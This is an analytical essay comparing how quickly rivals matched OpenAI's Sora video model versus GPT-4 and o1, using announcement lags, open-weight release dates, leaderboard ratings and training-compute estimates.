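# Why video generation capabilities spread faster than frontier language model capabilities

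## Sora, GPT-4 and o1, and the claim that video spread faster

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, an AI model that turns a written description into a video clip. Within about four months, several other firms had shown or begun to sell text-to-video systems that observers judged comparable. By contrast, rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. This difference led to the common claim that video generation capabilities spread from one developer to others faster than the most advanced ("frontier") language capabilities do.

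OpenAI's o1 is a counterexample to the claim that video spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1, a language model that works through long chains of steps before answering, in September 2024, and rivals also caught up with it quickly, in about four months. The spread of Sora's capabilities seems unusually fast compared with GPT-4 but not with o1, and an explanation of the speed of video has to account for both comparisons.

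### Terms

The word "diffusion" has two meanings in this subject. In the study of innovation, it means the passage of a new idea or technology from the people who have it first to everyone else. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* uses it in that sense, for the movement of trained models, code, datasets and insights between developers. In machine learning, a diffusion model, such as Sora, generates an image or a clip by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Here, "spread" means that a capability first shown by one developer becomes available from others, and "diffusion" refers only to the type of model.

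The leader is the developer that first shows a capability, and a follower is one that later matches it. The lag is the time between the two events, and it depends heavily on what counts as a match. For example, OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities, Google-owned DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later but delayed publishing it by about nine months. Meta's OPT-175B, which was as good as GPT-3 and which outside researchers could download, arrived 23 months after GPT-3.

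Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. Developers often do not report the total, so outsiders have to estimate it, according to *Estimation*, the notes to the research group Epoch AI's database of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

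Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and it uses computing power every time someone requests a clip or an answer. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its behaviour. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Such a release spreads the model's capabilities permanently. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that a developer cannot take the release back, since people who have the files can go on sharing them.

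### What the three systems could do

GPT-4 accepts text and images and writes text. OpenAI announced it on 14 March 2023, according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023), and its main evidence was a set of exams written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer under the same kind of test and 75.2% for the best system specially tuned for the benchmark. These are OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *GPT-4*, that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appeared only when a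 task was complex enough. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the text version at once, while software developers joined a waiting list.

Before Sora, commercial video generators such as Pika and Runway's Gen-2 made clips of a few seconds, according to *Sora* (2024), a review by researchers at Lehigh University and Microsoft Research. The review calls OpenAI's model the first to produce a full minute of video from a text instruction. Sora could generate high-definition video in widescreen or vertical format, with a moving camera, and people and objects usually stayed the same after something had hidden them from view. But OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), admits that Sora did not render shattering glass accurately, and OpenAI's preview page, *Sora*, gives the example of a person biting a cookie that shows no bite mark afterwards.

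OpenAI gave access to the previewed Sora only to red teamers, who test a model for possible harms, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. It first released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, when a faster version, Sora Turbo, became available to paying ChatGPT subscribers outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Its clips could be up to 20 seconds long, a third of the length shown in February. According to a later note on the launch post, OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

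o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model that its developer trains, mainly by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to reason at length before it replies. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 12% of the problems on average. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of 12 September, puts o1 at 74% with one attempt per problem. In simulated programming contests o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th, and on a set of difficult science questions o1 exceeded the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. An early version, o1-preview, went on general sale that day, and it was a good deal weaker than the headline model, with 45% on the AIME. An outside tester agreed about the size of the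 step even so: Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* ranks o1 well above every other language model then on the market.

GPT-4 and o1-preview were available as products on the day OpenAI announced them, but Sora remained a demonstration for almost ten months. A rival could therefore show a video model after OpenAI did and still sell one first. OpenAI also published test scores for GPT-4 and o1. For Sora it published sample clips and what it called a qualitative evaluation, so viewers later had to judge by eye whether a competitor had caught up.

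### The five-part explanation

A firm trying to match a leading model has to pay for computing, work out how to build the system, gather training data, and convince people that it has caught up. The usual explanation for why video generation spread faster is that all of this was easier for Sora's rivals than for GPT-4's, and that more firms were trying.

Training compute comes first in the chain because it determines which firms can try to build a model. OpenAI says that before GPT-4 it spent two years rebuilding its training software and worked with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, to design a supercomputer for training. If a competitive video model needs far fewer FLOP, a firm can rent existing machines instead, start sooner, and pay for another run if the first fails.

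A firm that has the machines also needs to know what to run on them. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition as one of its reasons. It also withheld Sora's implementation details, but it named the main ingredients and cited earlier papers on each. Sora is a diffusion transformer (a diffusion model built on the same type of network as GPT-4) that works on compressed video, and another model wrote detailed captions for its training clips. A follower who knows these ingredients can skip many of the experiments the leader ran to find out what works, though how many is debatable. The Lehigh and Microsoft reviewers wrote that OpenAI gave only a high-level idea of the method, which made it hard for other researchers to reproduce.

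Firms that copy a known design still need training data, and the explanation points to the large amount of video on the internet. If any competent firm can collect enough of it, followers do not lose months negotiating for data or producing it. However, *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, a survey by a researcher at the chip maker NVIDIA, says that high-quality video, especially with text descriptions attached, is much harder to collect at scale than images or text.

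Claims to have matched a leading model are also harder to check for video than for language. GPT-4's published MMLU score was almost 16 points above that of the best previous language model, so anyone could check whether a follower that claimed to equal it had closed the gap. Video has no such answer key because, as the NVIDIA researcher notes, many different clips can satisfy the same prompt equally well. A firm can publish its best clips and appear to match Sora while its model is still behind. Unlike cheap computing, a known method or plentiful data, looser evaluation leads observers to declare a match earlier without helping anyone build a matching system sooner.

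Lastly, the number of funded entrants matters because the lag ends when the fastest of them succeeds. If each rival independently has a one-in-five chance of matching the leader within four months, the probability that at least one succeeds is 36% with two rivals and 89% with ten. Real firms read the same papers and hire from the same talent pool, so their chances are not independent and the effect is smaller, but more entrants still make an early match more likely.

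These causes depend on each other. Low training costs bring in more firms, a published method lowers the cost of each attempt, and a low quality bar reduces the training a firm needs before viewers accept its model as Sora-level. Almost any mixture of these causes would probably produce many competitors, so we can't infer from the number of competitors alone which causes were responsible.

Comparing several cases tests the explanation better. GPT-4 fits well enough, since it had a very large training run, a secret method and strict tests, and it spread slowly. o1 fits badly, because OpenAI hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and measured o1 on problems with definite answers. If o1 nevertheless spread about as fast as Sora, a published method and loose evaluation cannot both be necessary for a short lag. Perhaps o1 was easy to match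 for some other reason, such as the low cost of adding reasoning to a language model that the follower already had.

The earlier spread of GPT-3-like models helps show how much weight to give each cause. Rethink Priorities identified access to compute as the main obstacle for developers of these models, followed by engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic insights were not significant bottlenecks, because data cost much less than compute and most of the insights had become public. Rethink Priorities roughly estimated that compute for a typical project cost about 16 times as much as labour and 31 times as much as the raw dataset. These ratios come from text models of 2020 to 2022 and may not carry over to video, where storage, filtering and captioning take more work. They do suggest that the overall explanation depends more on the claim about training compute than on any other.

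### Lambert's essay of June 2024

Much of this reasoning appears in *Text-to-video AI models are already abundant, but the products?*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published in his newsletter, Interconnects, the week Runway announced its Gen-3 model. In February, hardly any video models had been at Sora's level. By the time he wrote, Google had announced Veo, which he found extremely similar to Sora, and the Chinese service Kling had opened to influencers and public figures with a Chinese phone number. Luma's Dream Machine seemed to him half a tier below Sora and Veo, but anyone could sign up for it. Pika had been public since December 2023, though he considered its quality clearly a level behind.

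Lambert concluded from the number of players at Sora's level that "the cost and compute are dramatically lower" than for the leading language models. But he gave no figure in FLOP for any video model, and there could have been as many players because the method was well known, investors were generous or viewers were easily satisfied. Some players could also have started work before the preview. Pika and Runway were already selling video generators, and Midjourney, an image-generation company, had said that it would start training video models in January. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* reproduces a post from the day of the preview in which one of Sora's two lead researchers wrote that they had been working on it for a year. If a rival that announced a model in June 2024 needed just as long, it started before the preview.

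Lambert's argument from funding is stronger, though it also lacks direct measurements of cost. He observed that companies that had released such models to the public had often raised between 10 and 100 million dollars, and he supposed that training took a fraction of that. A start-up cannot spend much more than it has, so its funding sets a rough upper limit on what its model cost. Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, which would be more than a firm of that size could afford. This limit does not apply to Google, which had far more money, and the argument does not show what Sora cost OpenAI.

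Lambert acknowledged that he was guessing about the methods competitors used. He suspected that they all ran very similar systems, from the diffusion transformer to the data processing. He attributed this to OpenAI's published details and ordinary talk among engineers in Silicon Valley, since he thought there had been no high-profile leaks. He also believed that Sora had removed "a sort of mental block", because many people had expected such a model to work without knowing whether the available computing power and data were enough. Rethink Priorities had similarly found that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than any other factor to speed up imitation. But GPT-4 and o1 were also famous from their first day, so publicity cannot explain why GPT-4 took longer to match.

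The essay largely omits two parts of the explanation. Lambert expected developers to keep their datasets closed because relations with the people who make visual work were tense, but he did not argue that plentiful video had helped the followers. He also did not discuss evaluation, although his rankings in tiers and half-tiers show how people were judging video models at the time.

Lambert was more definite about what would come next. He thought that a publicly available model of Sora's quality was close, and that a newcomer would probably release a minimal video model with open weights, since firms already working on a stronger second generation had little to lose by releasing the first. The forecast of open weights held up. By January 2025, the NVIDIA researcher's survey listed CogVideoX, with versions of 2 and 5 billion parameters, and HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter model from the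 Chinese company Tencent, although Tencent was not the kind of newcomer Lambert had in mind.

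## How long rivals took to catch up

The table measures three time spans, each starting when OpenAI announced a model. The first ends when a rival first demonstrated a comparable model, the second when a rival first offered one to the public, and the third when a rival first published the weights of one. o1 has two rows, one for o1-preview and one for the stronger headline model that OpenAI announced on the same day.

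| Level to match | First demonstration | First public product | First open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (15 February 2024) | Veo, 14 May 2024: 89 days | Luma Dream Machine, 12 June 2024: 118 days | HunyuanVideo, 3 December 2024: 292 days |
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Gemini Ultra, 6 December 2023: 267 days | Gemini Ultra, 8 February 2024: 331 days | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024: 497 days |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024: 69 days | R1-Lite-Preview, same day: 69 days | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 November 2024: 77 days |
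| o1 (12 September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025: 130 days | DeepSeek-R1, same day: 130 days | DeepSeek-R1, same day: 130 days |

Sora's video generation capabilities spread faster than GPT-4's language capabilities. GPT-4's rivals took three times as long as Sora's to demonstrate a comparable model, almost three times as long to offer one to the public, and 1.7 times as long to publish the weights of one.

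Video generation capabilities did not spread faster than o1's. The first two lags for Sora, about three and four months, fall between the two listed for o1, so rivals caught up at roughly the same speed by those measures. Open-weight models took longer to catch up in video: the first one comparable to Sora took between nine and ten months, while one at o1's level was available after a little over four.

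### What counted as a match

Google said that Veo could make high-definition clips longer than a minute, which had been Sora's most unusual ability, but it offered outsiders only a waiting list. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou launched Kling on 6 June 2024, 112 days after the Sora preview, for the restricted group of users that Lambert described. Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone six days later. Its clips lasted about five seconds and Lambert ranked it half a tier below Sora, so a stricter comparison might use Runway's Gen-3 Alpha instead. Runway announced that model on 17 June and opened it to paying customers on 1 July, which would lengthen the product lag from 118 days to 137.

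The date when open-weight video models caught up is less certain. Tencent's evaluators preferred HunyuanVideo to Gen-3 Alpha and to a newer Luma model, but it produced clips of only about five seconds, so it was comparable to Sora in picture quality but not in length. Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 on 25 February 2025. Synced's *AI Video Generation Race Shifts from Capability to Profitability, Challenging Sora's Dominance* describes users on X and Reddit that spring who preferred Wan 2.1 or Google's Veo 2 to Sora. Posts from people who chose to comment are weak evidence of quality, but these users were comparing Wan with the released version of Sora. If Wan 2.1 was the first open-weight model to match Sora, the lag was 376 days from the Sora preview.

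An earlier candidate is Mochi 1, whose weights the start-up Genmo published in October 2024, about eight months after OpenAI previewed Sora, but blind votes give a reason to leave it out. On the website Arena, people choose between two anonymous outputs, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings, which predict how often voters will prefer one model to another. In the text-to-video standings of 12 May 2026 (Arena, 2026), Mochi 1 had 1007 points, the lowest of OpenAI's three models had 1070, and an open model from Alibaba had 1133. OpenAI's lowest-rated model is almost certainly the first Sora, since the other two are Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, its 63-point lead means that voters should prefer it to Mochi 1 about 59% of the time. The votes concern the Sora that OpenAI eventually released, which may have been weaker than the one it previewed.

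It is unclear whether Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%, but Google's method drew 32 reasoned answers to each question. In the simpler format OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced and put on sale on 4 March 2024, scored 86.8% in that format. If Claude 3 Opus counts as the first match, the lag for both a demonstration and a product becomes 356 days, which makes the contrast with Sora larger.

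The matches to o1 are easier to check because the developers used the same mathematics exam, the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that R1-Lite-Preview solved 52.5% of the problems, and Alibaba reported 50% for QwQ-32B-Preview. Both are above o1-preview's 45% but far below the full o1's 74%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. Google's first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, appeared on 19 December 2024, 98 days after OpenAI announced o1.

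All these lags start at an announcement, but by public release dates OpenAI had no lead in video. When the public could first use Sora, on 9 December 2024, Kling, Dream Machine and Gen-3 Alpha had been in use for months, and Tencent had published HunyuanVideo six days earlier.

### Hidden leads and head starts

The leader also has a capability for some time before announcing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model, and then spent about seven months testing and preparing it. Google therefore announced Gemini Ultra nearly 16 months after GPT-4's training ended, although only nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-4.

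OpenAI's announcements of Sora and o1 did not say when the models were finished. Sora's demonstration lag would equal GPT-4's only if OpenAI had held a finished Sora for almost 13 months before the preview, but one of its lead researchers said the team had been working on the model for a year in total. The tie between Sora and o1 is less certain, because it could be broken if OpenAI had held one of the finished models two months longer than the other before announcing it.

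The observed lag also leaves out the time a follower had already spent building its model when the leader made its announcement. Even if Kuaishou needed only six months to build Kling, it would have started in December 2023, before the Sora preview. It could have started after seeing Sora only if it built the model in under four months.

There is good evidence that such work was under way. When Google announced Veo, it listed several of its earlier video models that Veo built on, including Imagen Video from 2022 and Lumiere from January 2024. Researchers outside the large companies had also changed direction before Sora. In *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted papers at the three main computer-vision conferences and found that diffusion models overtook the older generative adversarial networks in 2023, with 44 papers to 25. By 2025 the diffusion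 count was 321, though much of that growth came after Sora's preview.

Some language model developers also had head starts. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and Google had announced PaLM, a very large language model, almost a year before. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Some rivals were therefore already at work when Sora, GPT-4 and o1 appeared, yet GPT-4 took about a year to match. A head start explains how rivals can catch up in less time than it takes to build a model. It explains the difference between the cases only if Sora's rivals had less work left than GPT-4's.

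The lags in the table measure how long OpenAI was the only firm with a capability. They depend partly on projects that other firms had already started for their own reasons, so a firm that started from nothing on the day of the Sora preview would have needed longer to catch up.

### Video with sound

The first Sora's clips were silent. On 20 May 2025, Google announced Veo 3, which generates video together with speech and sound effects. OpenAI announced Sora 2, which also produces sound, on 30 September, 133 days later. The gap was slightly longer than the product lag after the first Sora, and this time OpenAI was catching up with Google.

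Sora 2 was also close to Google's Veo in quality. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs its own blind votes, rated Google's updated Veo 3.1 at 1094 on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and two versions of Sora 2 at 1080 and 1072. At those ratings, voters should prefer Veo 3.1 in only about 52% or 53% of comparisons. This is a demanding test of Sora 2, because Veo 3.1 is stronger than the model OpenAI had to match.

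Other developers took longer. By December 2025, the list included two more models with sound, Seedance 1.5 pro from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Wan 2.6 from Alibaba. Voters rated them 1000 and 1029, well below Veo 3.1. xAI's Grok Imagine, Vidu Q3 Pro from the Chinese company Shengshu, and Kling 3.0 followed in January and February 2026, with best ratings between 1078 and 1099. Nine months after Veo 3, five developers had models within about 20 points of one another. By November 2026, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (Sutter, 2026) treated built-in sound as a basic requirement for a video model.

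In early October 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI published open weights for Ovi, a model that generates video and sound together. That was less than five months after Veo 3, but an open model as good as Google's took longer. The software company Lightricks launched LTX-2, which also generates sound, in October 2025 and published its weights in January 2026. Its better-rated version had 929 points in June 2026, and the ratings predict that voters would prefer Veo 3.1 to it about 72% of the time. An improved version from March, LTX-2.3, reached only 976.

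The first open model with sound that clearly reached Veo's level was H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！* (2026), MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and released its weights on 3 August, more than 14 months after Veo 3. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a leaderboard for video generated from a still image, H3 scored 1140 in October 2026 and Veo 3.1 scored 1028. Closed products with good sound had spread in about four months, as products comparable to Sora had, but an equally good open model took more than a year.

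### Seedance 2.0 and its rivals

ByteDance took the next large step. In Arena's (2026) standings of 6 March 2026, Google's best model led with 1381 points and ByteDance's best had 1255. By 12 May, a ByteDance model led with 1457, and one from ATH, an Alibaba unit, was second with 1435. The best model from any other company was Google's, with 1372.

The two new models were ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. Artificial Analysis dates Seedance 2.0 to March 2026 and HappyHorse-1.0 to April, but ByteDance had already launched Seedance 2.0 in China in February. HappyHorse-1.0 therefore followed one or two months later, depending on which Seedance date is used. On Artificial Analysis's June leaderboard for video with sound, both models scored 1211, more than 100 points above Kling 3.0. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance narrowly led Arena's early voting,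 1460 to 1444, and that Arena marked both ratings as preliminary.

A lag of one or two months is too short for Alibaba to have studied Seedance 2.0 and built a rival from scratch. The two companies more likely reached a similar level at about the same time. Google soon reached that level too. Artificial Analysis dates Google's Gemini Omni Flash to May, and in August the model had 1182 points on its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, compared with 1191 for Seedance 2.0. The difference is smaller than the combined margins of error.

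Clip length followed a similar course in the summer. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the 31 July launch post for Seedance 2.5, announced single clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, double the previous limit. Alibaba released Wan 3.0 in August, and Pinggy's *AI video generation*, a software vendor's guide, gives it the same 30-second limit. Wan 3.0 debuted in Arena's top three, according to the summary for the week of 31 August in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a series on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

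Kuaishou released Kling 4.0 in October 2026, but it is missing from the Arena standings for 16–22 November reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The only Kling model listed is the much older Kling 2.5 Turbo, so Arena's votes cannot show whether or when Kling 4.0 caught up. Google held the first three places that week with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (1540), its predecessor 1.1 (1513) and the original Omni Flash (1509). xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (1488) was fourth. Seedance 2.0 (1483), Seedance 2.5 (1479) and Wan 3.0 (1476) came next, tied within the margins of error.

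Voters evidently did not prefer Seedance 2.5 to the version it replaced, at least in Arena's short comparisons. Google's lead was larger but still modest: its best model should win about 57% of comparisons with xAI's. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reports a film-maker's claim about the next ByteDance model, but the company had not announced a date.

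### The distance between open and closed models

Arena's standings also show how far open video models trailed the best closed ones during 2026. The last column of the table gives the expected win rate, calculated from the gap with the Elo formula.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best-rated open model identified | Gap in points | Predicted preference for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
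| 6 March | Google, 1381 | Kandinsky, 1179 | 202 | 76% |
| 12 May | ByteDance, 1457 | Kandinsky, 1176 | 281 | 83% |
| 16–22 November | Google, 1540 | MiniMax H3, 1456 | 84 | 62% |

The gap between the best open models and the leader widened in spring because Seedance 2.0 set a new high while the best open models did not improve. H3 then closed most of it, and by late October no gap remained in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video votes. H3 scored 1140, level with FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5, both at 1138, and slightly above Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan 3.0, though the margins of error overlap.

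Another ranking puts H3 further ahead, but its method favours models that refuse less. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports that H3 scored 71.46 for image-to-video in the October results of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, compared with 67.38 for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and 64.63 for Seedance 2.5. SuperCLUE gave a zero whenever a model produced no clip, and some closed models, including the Gemini and Seedance models, refused or could not complete certain tasks because of rules on real people, content or length.

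MiniMax also left two modules of its full system out of the H3 download, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. One produces the system's highest resolution, and the other turns prompts and reference material into a structured plan. The downloadable version is limited to 768 lines of resolution, and companies with revenue of $20 million or more may not use it commercially. Individuals can still run it. In ASCII.jp's *とんでもない動画生成AIが出てきた*, a reviewer made a 15-second clip in about 20 minutes on a home computer with a high-end graphics card, and judged that the online version matched Seedance 2.0.

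If H3 did match Seedance 2.0, open-weight models took five or six months to catch up, compared with almost ten after the first Sora. Artificial Analysis's August votes support a match, with 1184 points for H3 and 1191 for Seedance. Arena's votes don't quite support one. In November, H3 was 27 points below Seedance 2.0 on Arena, which is beyond the margins of error, although a gap that size means voters should prefer Seedance in only 54% of comparisons. If matching requires a score within the margins of error, no open model had matched Seedance 2.0 on Arena eight or nine months after its release.

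The shorter lag also depends heavily on one company, MiniMax. If it had not published H3's weights, the gap between open and closed video models would have remained large. In November 2026, H3 scored 1159 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Pika H3 Flex, whose name suggests that Pika adapted MiniMax's model, scored 1124. The best open model from any other family, LTX-2.5 Fast, scored 939, which means voters should prefer H3 to it about 78% of the time.

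Alibaba published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 but, according to Pinggy, not those of Wan 2.7 and 3.0. The open-weight lag therefore depends on both how long it takes to build a comparable model and whether a developer that has built one is willing to publish its weights. Alibaba had a competitive model in August 2026, but releasing it without the weights did not shorten the lag.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight general AI models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, mostly for language, mathematics and programming. Open video models took longer, nearly ten months to become comparable to Sora and at least five to approach Seedance 2.0. This agrees with the contrast between Sora and o1, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate predates the video models of 2026 and is based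 on test scores instead of viewers' votes.

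## How much computing power a competitive video model needed

The usual explanation for Sora's short lag begins with the claim that a competitive video model needed far less training compute than GPT-4.

The claim could refer to OpenAI's own run or to its rivals' runs, which may have differed greatly in size. The rivals' runs matter more for explaining the lag, because the computing power they required determined who could follow. The size of OpenAI's run helps explain how they followed. If Sora took little computing power, other developers could build video models with little as well. If it took a lot, the followers either found a way to use less or settled for less capable models.

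Video developers usually publish GPU time instead of FLOP. GPUs are the chips that train most AI models, and the standard one in 2024 was NVIDIA's H100. Its theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations per second, according to *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of large training runs. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% of the peak typical for large runs. Video may be at the low end or below it, since *Innata-0* (2026) reports 25% for the main network in one text-to-video run, or 31% with the autoencoder's work included. At 35% of the peak, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general price trend, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

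Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI used older chips, but a training run of the same size on rented H100s would cost about $34 million.

### Sora's own training run

Because OpenAI withheld Sora's implementation details, every figure for its compute is an outside estimate. *Under The Hood*, a March 2024 analysis by the investment firm Factorial Funds, gives its full calculation. It starts from DiT, the 2023 image model that introduced the diffusion transformer. That is a sensible starting point because William Peebles, one of the two researchers behind DiT, later joined OpenAI and became a lead author of the Sora report.

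The largest DiT model had 675 million parameters and took about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train. Factorial Funds assumed that Sora had 20 billion parameters, so it multiplied DiT's compute by 30. It also assumed that OpenAI's dataset was 10 to 100 times larger than DiT's, but multiplied by only 4 to 10 to account for this. DiT had trained on the same images many times, which a developer with more data would avoid.

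The remaining factor covers the step from images to video. A one-minute clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. If Sora's autoencoder compressed every eight frames into one, the network had to process the equivalent of 180 images per clip. Factorial Funds assumed that still images made up half of the training data, and halved the factor to 90. Multiplying everything gives a low and a high estimate:

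- 10<sup>21</sup> × 30 × 4 × 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP
- 10<sup>21</sup> × 30 × 10 × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

On these numbers, Sora took between half as much compute as GPT-4 and about 30% more.

Factorial Funds called the estimate highly uncertain, and several of the assumptions behind it are weak. Nothing OpenAI published points to 20 billion parameters, and the estimate is proportional to that guess. The frame multiplier is probably too high, because it is calculated as if every training video were a minute long. Meta trained a comparable model on clips of 4 to 16 seconds. If Sora's training clips averaged ten seconds, the multiplier drops from 90 to 15, and the estimate drops to between 1.8 and 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

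Other simplifications make the estimate too low. Factorial Funds worked from images of 512 by 512 pixels, while a full high-definition frame has about eight times as many. It also assumed that computation grows in proportion to the number of frames. Hu and colleagues note that it often grows with the square of the amount of data when the network relates the parts of a video to one another, because it compares every patch with every other patch. It is hard to say whether these errors outweigh the ones that make the estimate too high.

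Factorial Funds converted its range into 4,211 to 10,528 H100s running for a month. Those numbers are right only if every chip runs at its theoretical peak throughout. At 35% of that peak, the same training would take 12,000 to 30,000 H100s for a month and cost $17 million to $43 million.

Epoch AI is much less definite. Its estimate for Sora Turbo, the version that OpenAI released, spans a hundredfold range, from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the 10th percentile to 10<sup>26</sup> at the 90th. In its list of the largest training runs, Epoch AI puts Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but labels all three entries speculative. Epoch AI reasons that Meta's Movie Gen took slightly under 10<sup>25</sup>, that viewers preferred Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and that OpenAI and Google had more computing power available than Meta had used.

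This is weak evidence. Better data or a better method could also have made Sora preferable, and Meta's training figures suggest that Movie Gen needed much less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Sora's training run may have been as large as GPT-4's or a twentieth of the size. Lambert's conclusion that video models cost dramatically less than the leading language models therefore has no firm support for Sora.

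### What the followers spent

Google, Kuaishou, Luma and Runway, the first to catch up with Sora, have not published their training compute. Epoch AI believes that most leading video models stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though it could not rule out that Kling exceeded it. The usable figures come from models that appeared between October 2024 and March 2025, so they show how much compute a competitive model needed within about a year of the Sora preview. The models of June 2024 may have needed more, because developers had had less time to make training efficient.

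Movie Gen is the best documented of them, a transformer with 30 billion parameters that Meta trained on up to 6,144 H100s (*Movie Gen*, 2024). Meta didn't report the total FLOP, but it listed how many images and clips the model processed at each stage, which is enough for a rough count. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which here is a small patch of compressed video. The listed stages come to about 9 trillion tokens and 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this kind of count to converting from GPU time because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were.

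The rule of six leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer compares each token with the others. The omission hardly matters for short texts, but Movie Gen's high-resolution clips were about 73,000 tokens long, and at that length attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the network. Including it raises the total to about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the figure Epoch AI uses. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a million GPU-hours for Movie Gen, which would be only 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A million hours is probably too low, because the chips would have had to run at about 90% of their peak to complete the published stages in that time.

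Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B is a better comparison for Movie Gen than GPT-4 is, because Meta trained both Llama and Movie Gen and published details of both in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, between four and twelve times as much as Movie Gen. Most of the difference came from model size, since Llama had more than 13 times as many parameters. It processed 15.6 trillion tokens, less than twice Movie Gen's total.

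ByteDance showed that a competitive video model could be smaller still. ByteDance Seed's *Seaweed-7B* (2025) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch in 665,000 H100-hours, or 27.7 days on 1,000 GPUs. The training took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 25 times less than GPT-4, and cost $1.3 million. ByteDance reports that the model matched or surpassed some much larger ones, and credits its choices in data selection, model design and training strategy. For example, ByteDance found that compressing video more heavily in the autoencoder made the main network learn faster than merging patches later.

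The only cost estimate for Step-Video-T2V, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, comes from a competitor. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2026) puts the cost of Step-Video-T2V and Movie Gen at five to ten times that of the Open-Sora Team's own $200,000 model, or $1 million to $2 million each. The count from Meta's training stages implies about $5 million for Movie Gen, so the Open-Sora Team may have underestimated what its competitors spent.

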